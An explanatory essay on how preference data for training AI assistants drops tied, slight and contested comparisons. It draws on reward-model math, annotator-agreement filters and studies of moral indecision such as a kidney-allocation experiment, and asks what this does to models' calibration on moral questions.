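# What alignment loses when ambiguous and contested comparisons are discarded

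## How comparisons become training data, and where pairs are dropped

In the preference-based training stage of building an AI assistant, developers adjust a language model toward the responses that people judge better. They show annotators, who are usually paid, a prompt with two responses and ask which response is better. The prompt and its two responses are called a preference pair. Thousands of these judgments, sometimes hundreds of thousands, shape how the model answers every user. In many projects, another AI model now makes some of the judgments.

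A pair of responses is ambiguous when individual annotators are undecided about it, and contested when annotators hold opposite preferences. Developers often remove such pairs before training, or ask the question in a way that doesn't record the doubt. They mostly do this to reduce noise, and for many prompts the loss may be trivial. The loss is harder to dismiss for moral questions, where doubt or disagreement may be the most accurate answer annotators can give.

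### From a comparison to a score

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to give any response a numerical score. The difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair is the reward gap. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, set out the usual recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method in which a language model learns to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one response beats another:

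P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. A has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is 1 higher, and 95% when its score is 3 higher. The formula's only outcomes are a win for A and a win for B, so it cannot represent a tie.

Training minimizes the log loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), summed over all pairs. This loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so a label of "A is better" always raises A's score relative to B's, and only labels favoring B have the opposite effect. If seven of ten labels on a pair favor A, the total loss is lowest when the model gives A a 70% chance of being preferred. A Bradley-Terry model can therefore represent a divided public, provided the dissenting labels stay in the data. This objective is still in ordinary use, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy,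 Diverse Sources* (2026) trains its reward models with it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss without a separate reward model. It computes a response's reward from the language model itself (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). The reward is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives the response and the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it. If a share γ of people truly prefer response A to response B, the ideal DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A rather than B by (γ / (1 − γ))^(1/β). An even split leaves the odds unchanged, and a small β magnifies any departure from it.

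Developers also measure how much annotators agree. The simplest statistic is a percentage, and Shen and colleagues cite agreement of 76% and 73% in two early projects. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. Two annotators who agree on 73% of two-way choices, when chance agreement is 50%, have a kappa of 0.46. On scales with several grades, developers tend to use a weighted version, which penalizes a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more than one between neighboring grades.

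### Where uncertain judgments disappear

The loss can begin with the questionnaire if it forces a choice, giving annotators no way to record a tie (a judgment that neither response is better). For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered three strengths of preference in each direction and an option for "neither response is valid", but none for "equally good". They left it out to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder. Annotators could skip a task they could not rate, but then no judgment was recorded. The follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used the same options for more than 40,000 pairs.

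Forcing annotators to choose between two responses can reveal real differences that separate scores miss. The HelpSteer2 annotators had also scored each response separately for helpfulness. When two responses got the same score, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, but showed no consistent preference in the rest.

Averaging can reintroduce near-even results, which a later step then removes. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments on each pair and rounded the result, so two slight votes for one response and one slight vote for the other became zero. They left these zeros, 22% of the pairs, out of training as low-confidence data. An earlier step had already cut 10% of tasks because even the three most similar judgments were too far apart. Together the two rules removed about three tasks in ten. In the 2025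 dataset, Wang and colleagues published the zeros but again did not train on them. They also noticed that zeros were common from one annotation vendor and rarer from another, and suspected that the second vendor had trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts. If so, the number of apparent ties depends partly on who runs the annotation.

Slight preferences are dropped next. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators to grade each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used only the top two grades to train the reward model and for DPO, and discarded the rest as pairs of similar responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an empirical reason for this kind of cut. Its scale did include "about the same", and ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later. They chose the same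 side again in 73.9% of cases where they had first said "much better", and in 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The researchers then tested models on the "much better" pairs only. With 75 comparisons in all, the difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if slight preferences carry less information, though still some.

The filter with the most variants is based on agreement between annotators. In the original *HelpSteer2* release, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) removed a pair when annotators' helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. This removed about 10% of the samples, and all stages of quality control together removed roughly half of the individual annotations. The team chose the threshold as a compromise, acknowledging that some of the differences came from subjectivity or individual preference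 rather than misunderstanding. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later used the unfiltered annotations and traced most of the disagreement to taste and interpretation.

Filtering of this kind also makes the data look more trustworthy. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments. Removing outlying judgments and tasks with widely spread ratings raised it to 0.843, and then removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. Kappa rose because the filter removed disagreements, not because the annotators agreed more, so a high kappa on a finished dataset is weak evidence that people saw the questions alike.

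Newer work follows the same pattern, often more strictly:

- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes a standard pipeline with three annotators per pair that discards pairs below 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is 67%, so only unanimous pairs survive.
- *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), on grammar correction, kept only pairs on which three AI judges were unanimous. In a check on 100 pairs, human annotators reached consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. The filter did favor clearer pairs, but more than a third of what it threw out was clear to people.
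- *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models that score long research reports, had three annotators with doctoral-level training rank the reports and discuss their differences. Where they still disagreed, the item went, on the ground that each response might have its own advantages.

According to the last of these reasons, the disagreement is a sign that the responses have different merits, but the item is dropped anyway.

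Replacing several labels with the majority label keeps the pair but discards how people split, so a pair that divided them six to four looks the same as one on which all ten agreed. Zhang and colleagues call majority labeling standard practice in reward modeling, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists majority human voting as the source of the labels in several current preference datasets.

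Finally, developers select pairs by the size of the reward gap. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an online training stage in which Alibaba's model produced several responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the most and least preferred to form a DPO pair. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on how many responses to sample, describes two strategies for building DPO pairs. One always draws 16 responses, pairs the best with the worst, and drops the prompt if all 16 score the same. The Japanese project LLM-jp required a minimum gap. Its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI judge that scored four responses to each prompt. For helpfulness, a pair entered training only if the best response scored above 6 out of 10 and beat the worst by at least 2 points.

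In these last cases, the rule keeps close comparisons from being made, but it discards no human judgments, because nobody had compared the middling responses. Large gaps don't suit every purpose. *DeepResearch RewardBench* excludes pairs more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale because easy pairs make a poor test.

### The ETHICS dataset

Most of the datasets above cover general requests, code and science. ETHICS is entirely about morality, with more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgments. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded scenarios with low agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment when they asked workers to write short scenarios. For longer ones, they used a Reddit forum where users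 vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

One part of ETHICS is effectively a set of preference pairs. Workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and other workers ranked the same scenarios again. The team dropped sets with substantial disagreement and trained models on the rest with the same log loss used to train reward models.

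Hendrycks and colleagues designed the dataset to measure basic moral knowledge, not to instill it, and a test of basic knowledge needs settled answers. They also collected about 1,000 contentious cases separately, to see whether models could recognize that they were contentious. But a high score on the main test shows only that a model can predict moral judgments where people already agree.

### Ten annotators and one hard question

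An invented example shows what each practice does to a single record. A user writes that her father is dying and has asked to stop treatment, and she wants to know what the family should do. Answer A advises them to follow his wish, and answer B advises them to continue treatment while any chance of recovery remains. Of ten annotators, four prefer A, three prefer B and three call it a tie. One of the four who prefer A has a strong preference, as do two of the three who prefer B.

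| Practice | What remains of the record | Share for A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4 for A, 3 for B, 3 ties | 40%, with 30% ties |
| Offer no tie option | Anything from 7–3 for A to 6–4 for B | 40% to 70% |
| Delete ties | 4 for A, 3 for B | 57% |
| Delete slight preferences and ties | 1 for A, 2 for B | 33% |
| Delete pairs below 70% agreement | Nothing | – |
| Take the most common choice | One label: A is better | 100% |
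| Select pairs by large reward gap | Probably nothing, as the two scores would be close | – |

The same ten people's answers can thus become a weak lean to A, a lean to B, a unanimous verdict for A, or no data, and these differences affect training. If the ties are deleted, the Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is lowest at a reward gap of ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the pair gets a single majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the pair pushes the scores apart for as long as training lasts.

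DPO can magnify the effect. With the β of 0.1 that Meta used for Llama 3, a four-to-three split multiplies the ideal model's odds of giving answer A rather than B by about 18. If each tie counted as half a vote for each side, the factor would be about 7. With the β of 0.5 that LLM-jp used, the factors would be 1.8 and 1.5. So some of a model's decisiveness can come from the training settings, even when no votes are dropped.

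### The argument to test

The case against dropping these pairs rests on three premises, each of which could be false while the others hold.

1. *Uncertain and plural moral cases are over-represented among the dropped pairs.* Filters that act on disagreement will remove moral cases more often if moral cases divide people more often. That is plausible, but the 10% and 22% in the HelpSteer2 data count all subjects together, and many of those pairs may turn on length or layout.
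2. *Dropping them distorts what is learned.* A reward model trained only on clear pairs, those with a strong or widely shared preference, might still give two close responses close scores, having learned from the clear pairs what makes a response better. The premise needs evidence that it does not.
3. *The result is a model miscalibrated about moral ambiguity.* Calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses and the frequency that confidence is meant to track, here the share of people who hold a view. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss a failure of this kind. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of labels at random, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while their stated probabilities slid toward 50%. On one dataset the calibration error fell by half, from 0.183 to 0.086. Random flips are not moral disagreement, but the result does show that conflicting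 labels can change a model's confidence a good deal more than its choice of winner.

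## Indecision: why one person may decline to choose

In the example of the dying father, three of the ten annotators called the comparison a tie. One may think the two answers are equally good, another may want to know how long the father could live, and the third may feel that strangers should not decide, but their records look the same. If ties carry different information, any single rule for handling them, such as deleting them or counting half a vote for each side, will mishandle some of them.

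### What a tie can mean

Philosophers, psychologists and economists have proposed many reasons for indecision, and *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reviews several of them. The examples below are invented, except for the young man, who comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. The last column gives the likely effect of slightly improving one option.

| Reason for the tie | Example | If one option becomes slightly better |
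|---|---|---|
| The options are equal | Two food banks would turn a donation into the same meals for equally hungry people | The improved option wins |
| The difference is too small to notice | One food bank wastes slightly less, but its accounts don't show it | The improvement may go unnoticed too, but a larger one settles it |
| Both are good | A village needs a midwife and a vaccination campaign, and can afford one | Often nothing, as people still hate to give up the other |
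| Both are bad | A manager must dismiss one of two good workers | Often nothing, as neither choice becomes acceptable |
| Each is better in some respect | Telling a friend a painful truth is more honest, and silence is kinder | Often nothing, as the conflict remains |
| The options are on a par, or incomparable | A young man can join the Free French or stay with his mother, who has already lost a son to the war | Nothing |
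| Information is missing | A shop worker sees a colleague take cash and doesn't know whether the owner agreed | Nothing, until someone supplies the fact |
| The person doesn't want the responsibility | A daughter thinks treatment should stop but wants the doctor to decide | Nothing, as she already has a view |

The reasons can overlap. For instance, a conflict between honesty and kindness may leave two options on a par, and someone who lacks information may also be glad not to be responsible. Preference models usually treat a tie as meaning that the options are about equally good, which is true only in the first two rows.

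### Equality, parity and incomparability

The last column relies on what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets it out in three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. A saving of 1%, for example, would settle the choice between the two food banks. Now suppose the young man learns that his mother will get a slightly larger pension if he stays. That makes staying better than it was, but few people would say it settles the matter. If it doesn't, staying and leaving were not equally good to begin with.

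If the options are not equally good, three explanations remain. One option may be better even though no one can tell. The options may be incomparable, so that no relation of value holds between them. Or, as Chang proposes, they may be on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's later paper *Hard Choices* describes parity as a difference that has a size but doesn't favor either option.

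Chang argues against ignorance as the explanation with an example about dessert. Someone finds lemon sorbet neither tastier nor less tasty than apple pie. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the person still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation because people are the authorities on what tastes better to them. They have no such authority over moral questions, and for these Chang has a weaker argument. A committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly may conclude, on positive evidence, that neither shows more talent. Anyone who insists there is a hidden ranking must explain why careful people so often make the same mistake, which is a fair demand but doesn't prove that no hidden ranking exists. The distinction matters in practice because more information or better-trained annotators could resolve a tie that comes from ignorance, but not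 one that comes from parity.

The case for parity over incomparability relies on a chain of small differences. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, yet they don't seem equally creative. A series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, could run from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. Mozart is plainly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. If no single small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. The argument depends mostly on that premise about small steps, which a believer in incomparability has little reason to accept.

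In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) gave the small-improvement test to people recruited online. Some compared careers at two law firms, and others compared a career as a lawyer with one as an artist. The researchers then added two extra holidays to one option and asked again. Among those who had first said that neither option was better, 9.8% were still undecided between the law firms, compared with 78.6% (33 of 42) between law and art.

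Many ties, at least about careers, are therefore not judgments of equality. But the argument also requires people to see the bonus as an improvement, and only 20 of those 33 people said that the legal career with extra holidays was better than the same career without them. For the other 13, the bonus may have been too small to matter. Counting only the 20, about half of the 42 ties were something other than equality. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, found that of 21 people who remained undecided between two drinks after a 5% discount on one, only 6 preferred the discounted drink to the same drink at full price. Among other people who were asked only that last question, 85% preferred the discounted drink.

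Messerli and Reuter also looked for signs of incomparability. They reasoned that if two careers can't be compared, people who pick one once it comes with extra holidays must be choosing the holidays, so those who care most about holidays should need the fewest. Among 71 people undecided between law and architecture, the number of extra holidays they demanded had almost no correlation with how much they valued holidays (r = −0.07). The result favors parity or something close to it, but a null result from 71 people and one pair of careers is weak evidence.

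A person's readiness to toss a coin is a poor guide to why they are undecided. In *Hard Choices*, Chang holds that a coin toss suits equal options but not options on a par, where people should commit themselves to one or drift into it. Most people don't seem to make that distinction. When Reuter and Messerli asked about courses of study, 15 of 29 people with a hard choice thought a coin toss appropriate, as did 14 of 25 whose options seemed equal. Choices between drinks and between events showed no significant difference either. The stakes had a clearer effect, since 74.7% would accept a coin toss to decide which country to live in for one year, but only 50% would for 25 years.

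### The kidney experiment

McElfresh and colleagues offered this option in their first study. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, knowing that the other would probably die within a year. They also knew each patient's age, drinking habits before diagnosis and number of dependent children. On each of 15 questions, 62 people could pick a patient or "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", while 60 others had to pick a patient. The same patient got more votes in both groups on every question, so the coin option changed only the margins.

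The first group cast 581 votes for majority patients, 74 for minority patients and 275 for the coin (30% of all answers). The second group, which had to choose a patient, cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for minority patients. McElfresh and colleagues used these counts to test two common ways of handling indecision. If undecided people would split as the others do, dropping their answers should give the same majority share as forced choice. If they are evenly torn, counting each of their answers as half a vote for each side should give that share.

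| Treatment | Majority share, all 15 questions | Question 1 | Question 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the undecided | 88.7% | 86% | 81% |
| Count half a vote for each side | 77.3% | 71% | 64% |
| Forced choice | 83.4% | 63% | 90% |

Overall, dropping undecided responses gave a majority share 5 points higher than forced choice did, and counting each one as half a vote for each option gave a share 6 points lower. McElfresh and colleagues rejected the assumptions behind both methods at p < 0.01. Their test treats every vote as independent, although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

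We can also use the counts to roughly estimate how the undecided would have voted. For the first group to reach 83.4%, about 195 of its 275 coin flips, or 71%, would have to go to the majority patient. The undecided seem to lean the same way as the decided, but less strongly. This estimate assumes that the groups with and without the coin option were otherwise alike, and that removing the option doesn't change the choices of people who wouldn't have used it.

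The results differ a great deal between questions. On question 10, 35 of 62 people wanted the coin, yet 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. On question 1, 26 people wanted the coin (the published table has 2, but only 26 fits the totals), and the forced choices split 38 to 22, more evenly than half votes would predict. With about 60 people in each group, these percentages could easily be off by ten points, but even allowing for that, neither rule comes close to predicting the forced choices on both questions.

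This difference would affect a reward model. If it were trained on the forced choices from question 10, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest at a reward gap of 2.2. The best gap would be 1.5 with the coin flips dropped and 0.6 with them counted as half votes.

McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin, most did. The researchers suggest that forced choice is biased against people who drink more than average. Most participants do seem to give the extra drink some weight, but not enough to decide who lives. Forced choices show which patient participants favor but not how much weight they give the difference, so it would be wrong to treat those choices as the truth and the coin flips as errors.

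The same example exposes a weakness in the small-improvement test. Two patients who differ by one drink are close to being equal options with a small improvement added to one, yet people stay undecided. Some of them probably think that both patients deserve an equal chance. McElfresh and colleagues mention this explanation, and also that people may flip a coin to avoid a hard decision or personal responsibility. If fairness is the motive, people who choose the coin flip favor a lottery on moral grounds, so it is wrong to call them undecided.

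### Which explanation fits whom

To compare explanations, McElfresh and colleagues turned several of them into formulas. Each person gives patient i a utility u(i), a weighted sum of the patient's features. Each of the three answers (patient i, patient j or the coin) then gets a score S, and the chance of an answer r depends on how its score compares with the others:

P(r) = e^S(r) / (e^S(i) + e^S(j) + e^S(coin))

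The models differ in how they compute the scores. In all of them, λ is a personal threshold.

| Model | Score for patient i | Score for the coin | The coin is likely when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ (difference) | u(i) − u(j) | λ | the utilities are close |
| Max-δ (difference) | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × abs(u(i) − u(j)) − λ | the utilities are far apart |
| Min-U (desirability) | u(i) | λ | both utilities are low |
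| Max-U (desirability) | u(i) | 2 × min(u(i), u(j)) − λ | both utilities are high |
| Dom (conflict) | i's smallest advantage over j on any feature | λ | neither patient is better on every feature |

Under Min-δ with a threshold of 1, for example, a person flips the coin 58% of the time when the utilities are equal and 27% of the time when they differ by 2. Closeness also matters under Max-U, despite its name, because its formula gives the coin the top score only if the worse patient's utility exceeds the threshold by more than the gap between the two patients' utilities.

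None of McElfresh and colleagues' formulas covers missing information, a wish to avoid responsibility, or parity. They present Chang's parity, alongside Min-δ, as a perceived difference too small to support a preference, but for Chang two things on a par can be very different.

In Study 2, new participants each judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. After attention checks, 132 people remained in each group, with and without the coin. The researchers set aside the 26 people in the coin group who never used it. They fitted every model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. For comparison, they added a standard logit model (the same family as Bradley-Terry), random guessing and a small neural network.

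Among the 106 people who used the coin, Min-δ fitted best for 29, Max-U for 22, Max-δ for 11 and Min-U for 8. The logit model was best for 5 people, guessing for one and Dom for nobody. The neural network was best for the other 30, but it had largely memorized its training answers, and for the median person it did slightly worse than guessing on answers it had not been trained on. Min-δ, the usual assumption that people are undecided when the options are nearly equal, therefore fitted more people best than any other indecision model, but fewer than a third of the total.

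The differences in predictive performance between models are small, however. For the median person, Max-U gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 44%, compared with 43% for Min-δ, 41% for the logit model and 33% for guessing. With 20 test answers per person, luck could decide which model ranks first. The ranking also changed when McElfresh and colleagues modeled groups. For a panel of 20 people, Max-U and a mixture of two models did best. When the researchers trained the models on 100 people and predicted the whole population, the neural network did best overall and Min-δ did best among the indecision models. The data give stronger support to the claim that people differ in why they decline to choose than to any count of how many people have each reason.

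In the forced-choice group, Max-U was the best fit for only one of 132 people, while Min-δ and Max-δ together were best for 57 and the logit model for 4. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that indecision shapes people's answers even when they can't express it. They suggest that Max-U may have nearly disappeared because people stop reasoning that way when they have to choose, or because the modeling assumptions are wrong. The success of the difference models may also be partly an artifact. The researchers capped the weights from which all the models compute utility, but the difference models' formulas put the two patients' scores twice as far apart as the utilities, so these models can represent sharper preferences.

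### How people choose when they are torn

Vote counts can't show what people are thinking when they have to choose without the option of a coin flip. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public while they chose between kidney patients. Each patient was described by six features, including years of life gained, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes. All 20 saw two pairs that people in an earlier study had found difficult and had often judged differently the second time. They split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other.

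Most participants began by simplifying the problem. They ignored features they thought irrelevant, and several dismissed differences that seemed minor, such as two years on the waiting list. If they were still torn, eight of the 20 decided by a single prominent feature, and four gave each patient points. The deciding feature varied. On one pair, a participant who felt undecided went by the years of life gained. Another thought the good and bad points canceled out and chose whoever had waited longest. Both choices would appear as ordinary votes in a preference dataset, though the second participant had come close to calling it a tie.

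Tie-breakers of this kind could explain why half votes do so badly on some questions. Forced choices look almost unanimous when nearly everyone falls back on the same minor consideration, as on question 10 of the kidney experiment, but they divide when people fall back on different ones. This is a conjecture, since nobody interviewed the participants.

The interviews also revealed the two reasons that the formulas omit. Four people wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their judgment. One participant chose a patient but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math", so as not to feel guilty. During the interviews, four people revised their view of whether a feature should count as they were explaining it. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that people may reason differently in an experiment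 than in real life, and that their stated reasons may leave out considerations that affected the choice. Interviews with twenty volunteers also can't establish how common these reasons are.

All these participants made hypothetical choices, and most of the kidney data come from American online workers who saw three facts about each patient. Real decisions involve more information and more guilt, which could make indecision more or less common. Annotators of AI responses compare two pieces of writing about a dilemma and don't have to resolve it, so someone who is torn about ending a father's treatment may still clearly prefer the answer that explains the choice better. They also have less reason to want a lottery, because their choice doesn't decide who gets a kidney. The 30% rate of coin flips is therefore not an estimate of how often annotators would declare a tie if developers let them.

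## Disagreement between people: how much of it concerns values

The coin flips in the kidney experiment came from people who declined to choose, whereas agreement filters mostly remove comparisons in which annotators chose different answers. To test the first premise, that these filters remove moral cases disproportionately, we need to know what annotators disagree about.

### Opposite labels and opposite preferences

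A pair is contested when people have opposite preferences, but a dataset contains only labels, and opposite labels can arise in other ways. An annotator may click on the wrong response or overlook a false statement, and would change the label if someone pointed this out. Annotators may also read an unclear prompt differently, and would agree if they knew what the user meant. Undecided annotators who have to choose may pick different responses. People still disagree about a contested pair after everyone has read carefully and understood the task, as might happen with the two answers about the dying father.

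Labeling mistakes alone can produce a lot of apparent disagreement. Suppose four annotators always prefer the same response, but each gives the wrong label one time in ten, at random. Their labels will differ on 34% of pairs, or 27% with three annotators.

People can also disagree about pairs that raise no moral question. For example, they may think carefully about whether a recipe needs headings and still never agree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a position paper on variation in human labels, argues that differences in preference labels express the diversity of human values and that developers are wrong to discard them as errors. That is right about some pairs, but a disagreement about headings need not reflect a difference in values.

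### Ten causes of disagreement

The most direct evidence on general-purpose data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and could call one response significantly or slightly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs before filtering, with three to five annotators per pair. Its annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from those scores, treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

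*Diverging Preferences* classes a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Strong disagreements, where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, were more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

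Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | A long or a short answer on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a response | A faulty answer to a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
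| Unclear task | A request to "pretend" to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A simpler or a more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to hit a pet | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
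| Compliance against refusal | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum that one response declines to work out | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Differences of style are clearly the most common cause. None of the ten categories is explicitly moral, though safety and the two kinds of refusal come closest. About a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref involved a refusal, compared with 4% in HelpSteer2. The refusals in HelpSteer2 may have had nothing to do with morality, since capabilities also account for 4% there and safety for none.

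The two answers about the dying father don't fit neatly into any category in this table, because neither is a refusal and they differ in the moral advice they give. Zhang and colleagues built their categories from the pairs they read, so they would probably have added one for such cases if these had been common. Some could still have been classified under another heading, such as an unclear task.

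The samples were small. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). In a sample of 100, a measured share of 16% is compatible with a true share between about 10% and 24%, and finding no cases is compatible with a true share of up to 3%.

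Inferring causes from the text of the responses is also a problem because most pairs of responses differ in length, so a reader looking for an explanation of a disagreement will often find that one. Zhang and colleagues coded only pairs on which annotators diverged. If pairs on which annotators agreed differ in length just as often, verbosity explains less of the disagreement than it appears to in the table.

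### Where the prompts come from

The gap between 16% and 0% for safety probably comes more from the prompts than from the annotators. Wang and colleagues took over 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and told annotators to flag unsafe content. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, many of which people wrote to provoke a harmful answer. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues removed tasks with harmful or illegal content, bias or stereotypes before anyone compared the responses. Counts of disagreement therefore leave out some morally charged cases, which are removed before annotators can disagree about them.

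Disagreement over refusals seems more common among the most divisive prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that predicts a spread of scores to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests, and read the 50 that the model rated most divisive. Whether to comply or refuse was an issue in 21 of these (42%), compared with 4% or 5% of ordinary diverging pairs. The comparison is loose, since a model picked the prompts and some of the refusals were not moral (in one case, the assistant couldn't view an image). But if the pattern holds, a filter that removes only the sharpest disagreements could remove a larger proportion of refusals than the table implies.

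### Values behind other reasons

Annotators may disagree because of their values without mentioning them. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons people give for preferring a response. They used PRISM, an existing dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and gave feedback. They kept only conversations about values or controversial subjects, and used an AI classifier to sort the reasons in each person's written feedback.

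Only 11.4% of the feedback cited agreement with the response's values. Helpfulness came up in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%, and many people gave several reasons. The share citing values rose from 5.7% in the quarter of pairs with the most similar values to 15.5% in the next quarter, then fell to 13.9% and 10.4% as the two responses' values grew further apart.

Values rarely come up in these conversations, which were selected for being about values, so they presumably come up even less in ordinary preference data. But these are one person's stated reasons, not causes of disagreement between people. They may also understate the role of values, because someone who shares an answer's outlook may just call it helpful or accurate.

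Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, give reasons to suspect this. They studied what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of a question, and some wanted unpopular claims they thought political correctness suppresses. In one conversation the researchers checked, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. That user and an immunologist could prefer different responses in the same pair and both give accuracy as their reason.

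Direct conflict over how AI should behave was less common. Guardrails came up in 11% of the answers. Of the people who mentioned them, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. The 23% who rejected them were only 38 of the 1,500 participants, or about 3%. More would probably have objected if the survey had asked about guardrails directly, since people wrote only a few sentences about whatever came to mind. Human-like behavior came up in 15% of the answers, with 57% of those people in favor and 33% against. All these figures are approximate, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49).

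### Accepting both answers

Opposite labels can also exaggerate a conflict over values. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysians prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people.

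One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three people accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If those two had been forced to choose, they might have picked different answers, and the comparison would have looked contested even though neither objected to either answer. A filter that removes such a comparison discards evidence that both answers are acceptable, which a model could use.

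The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The result shows that these participants were tolerant, but not that particular alternatives had unusual support. Chua and colleagues also chose the prompts because they were value-laden, so we can't tell from this study how common such cases are in ordinary data.

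### Disagreement about harmlessness

If moral questions divide people more than other questions do, people should disagree more about which response is less harmful than about which is more helpful. Anthropic's early preference dataset has separate parts for the two questions. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed the reliability of its labels, building on their 2024 work on HH-Clean, a cleaned version of the dataset. For HH-Clean, they had eight highly ranked reward models score each pair. Few or none of the models agreed with the human label on about 39% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 21% of the helpfulness pairs.

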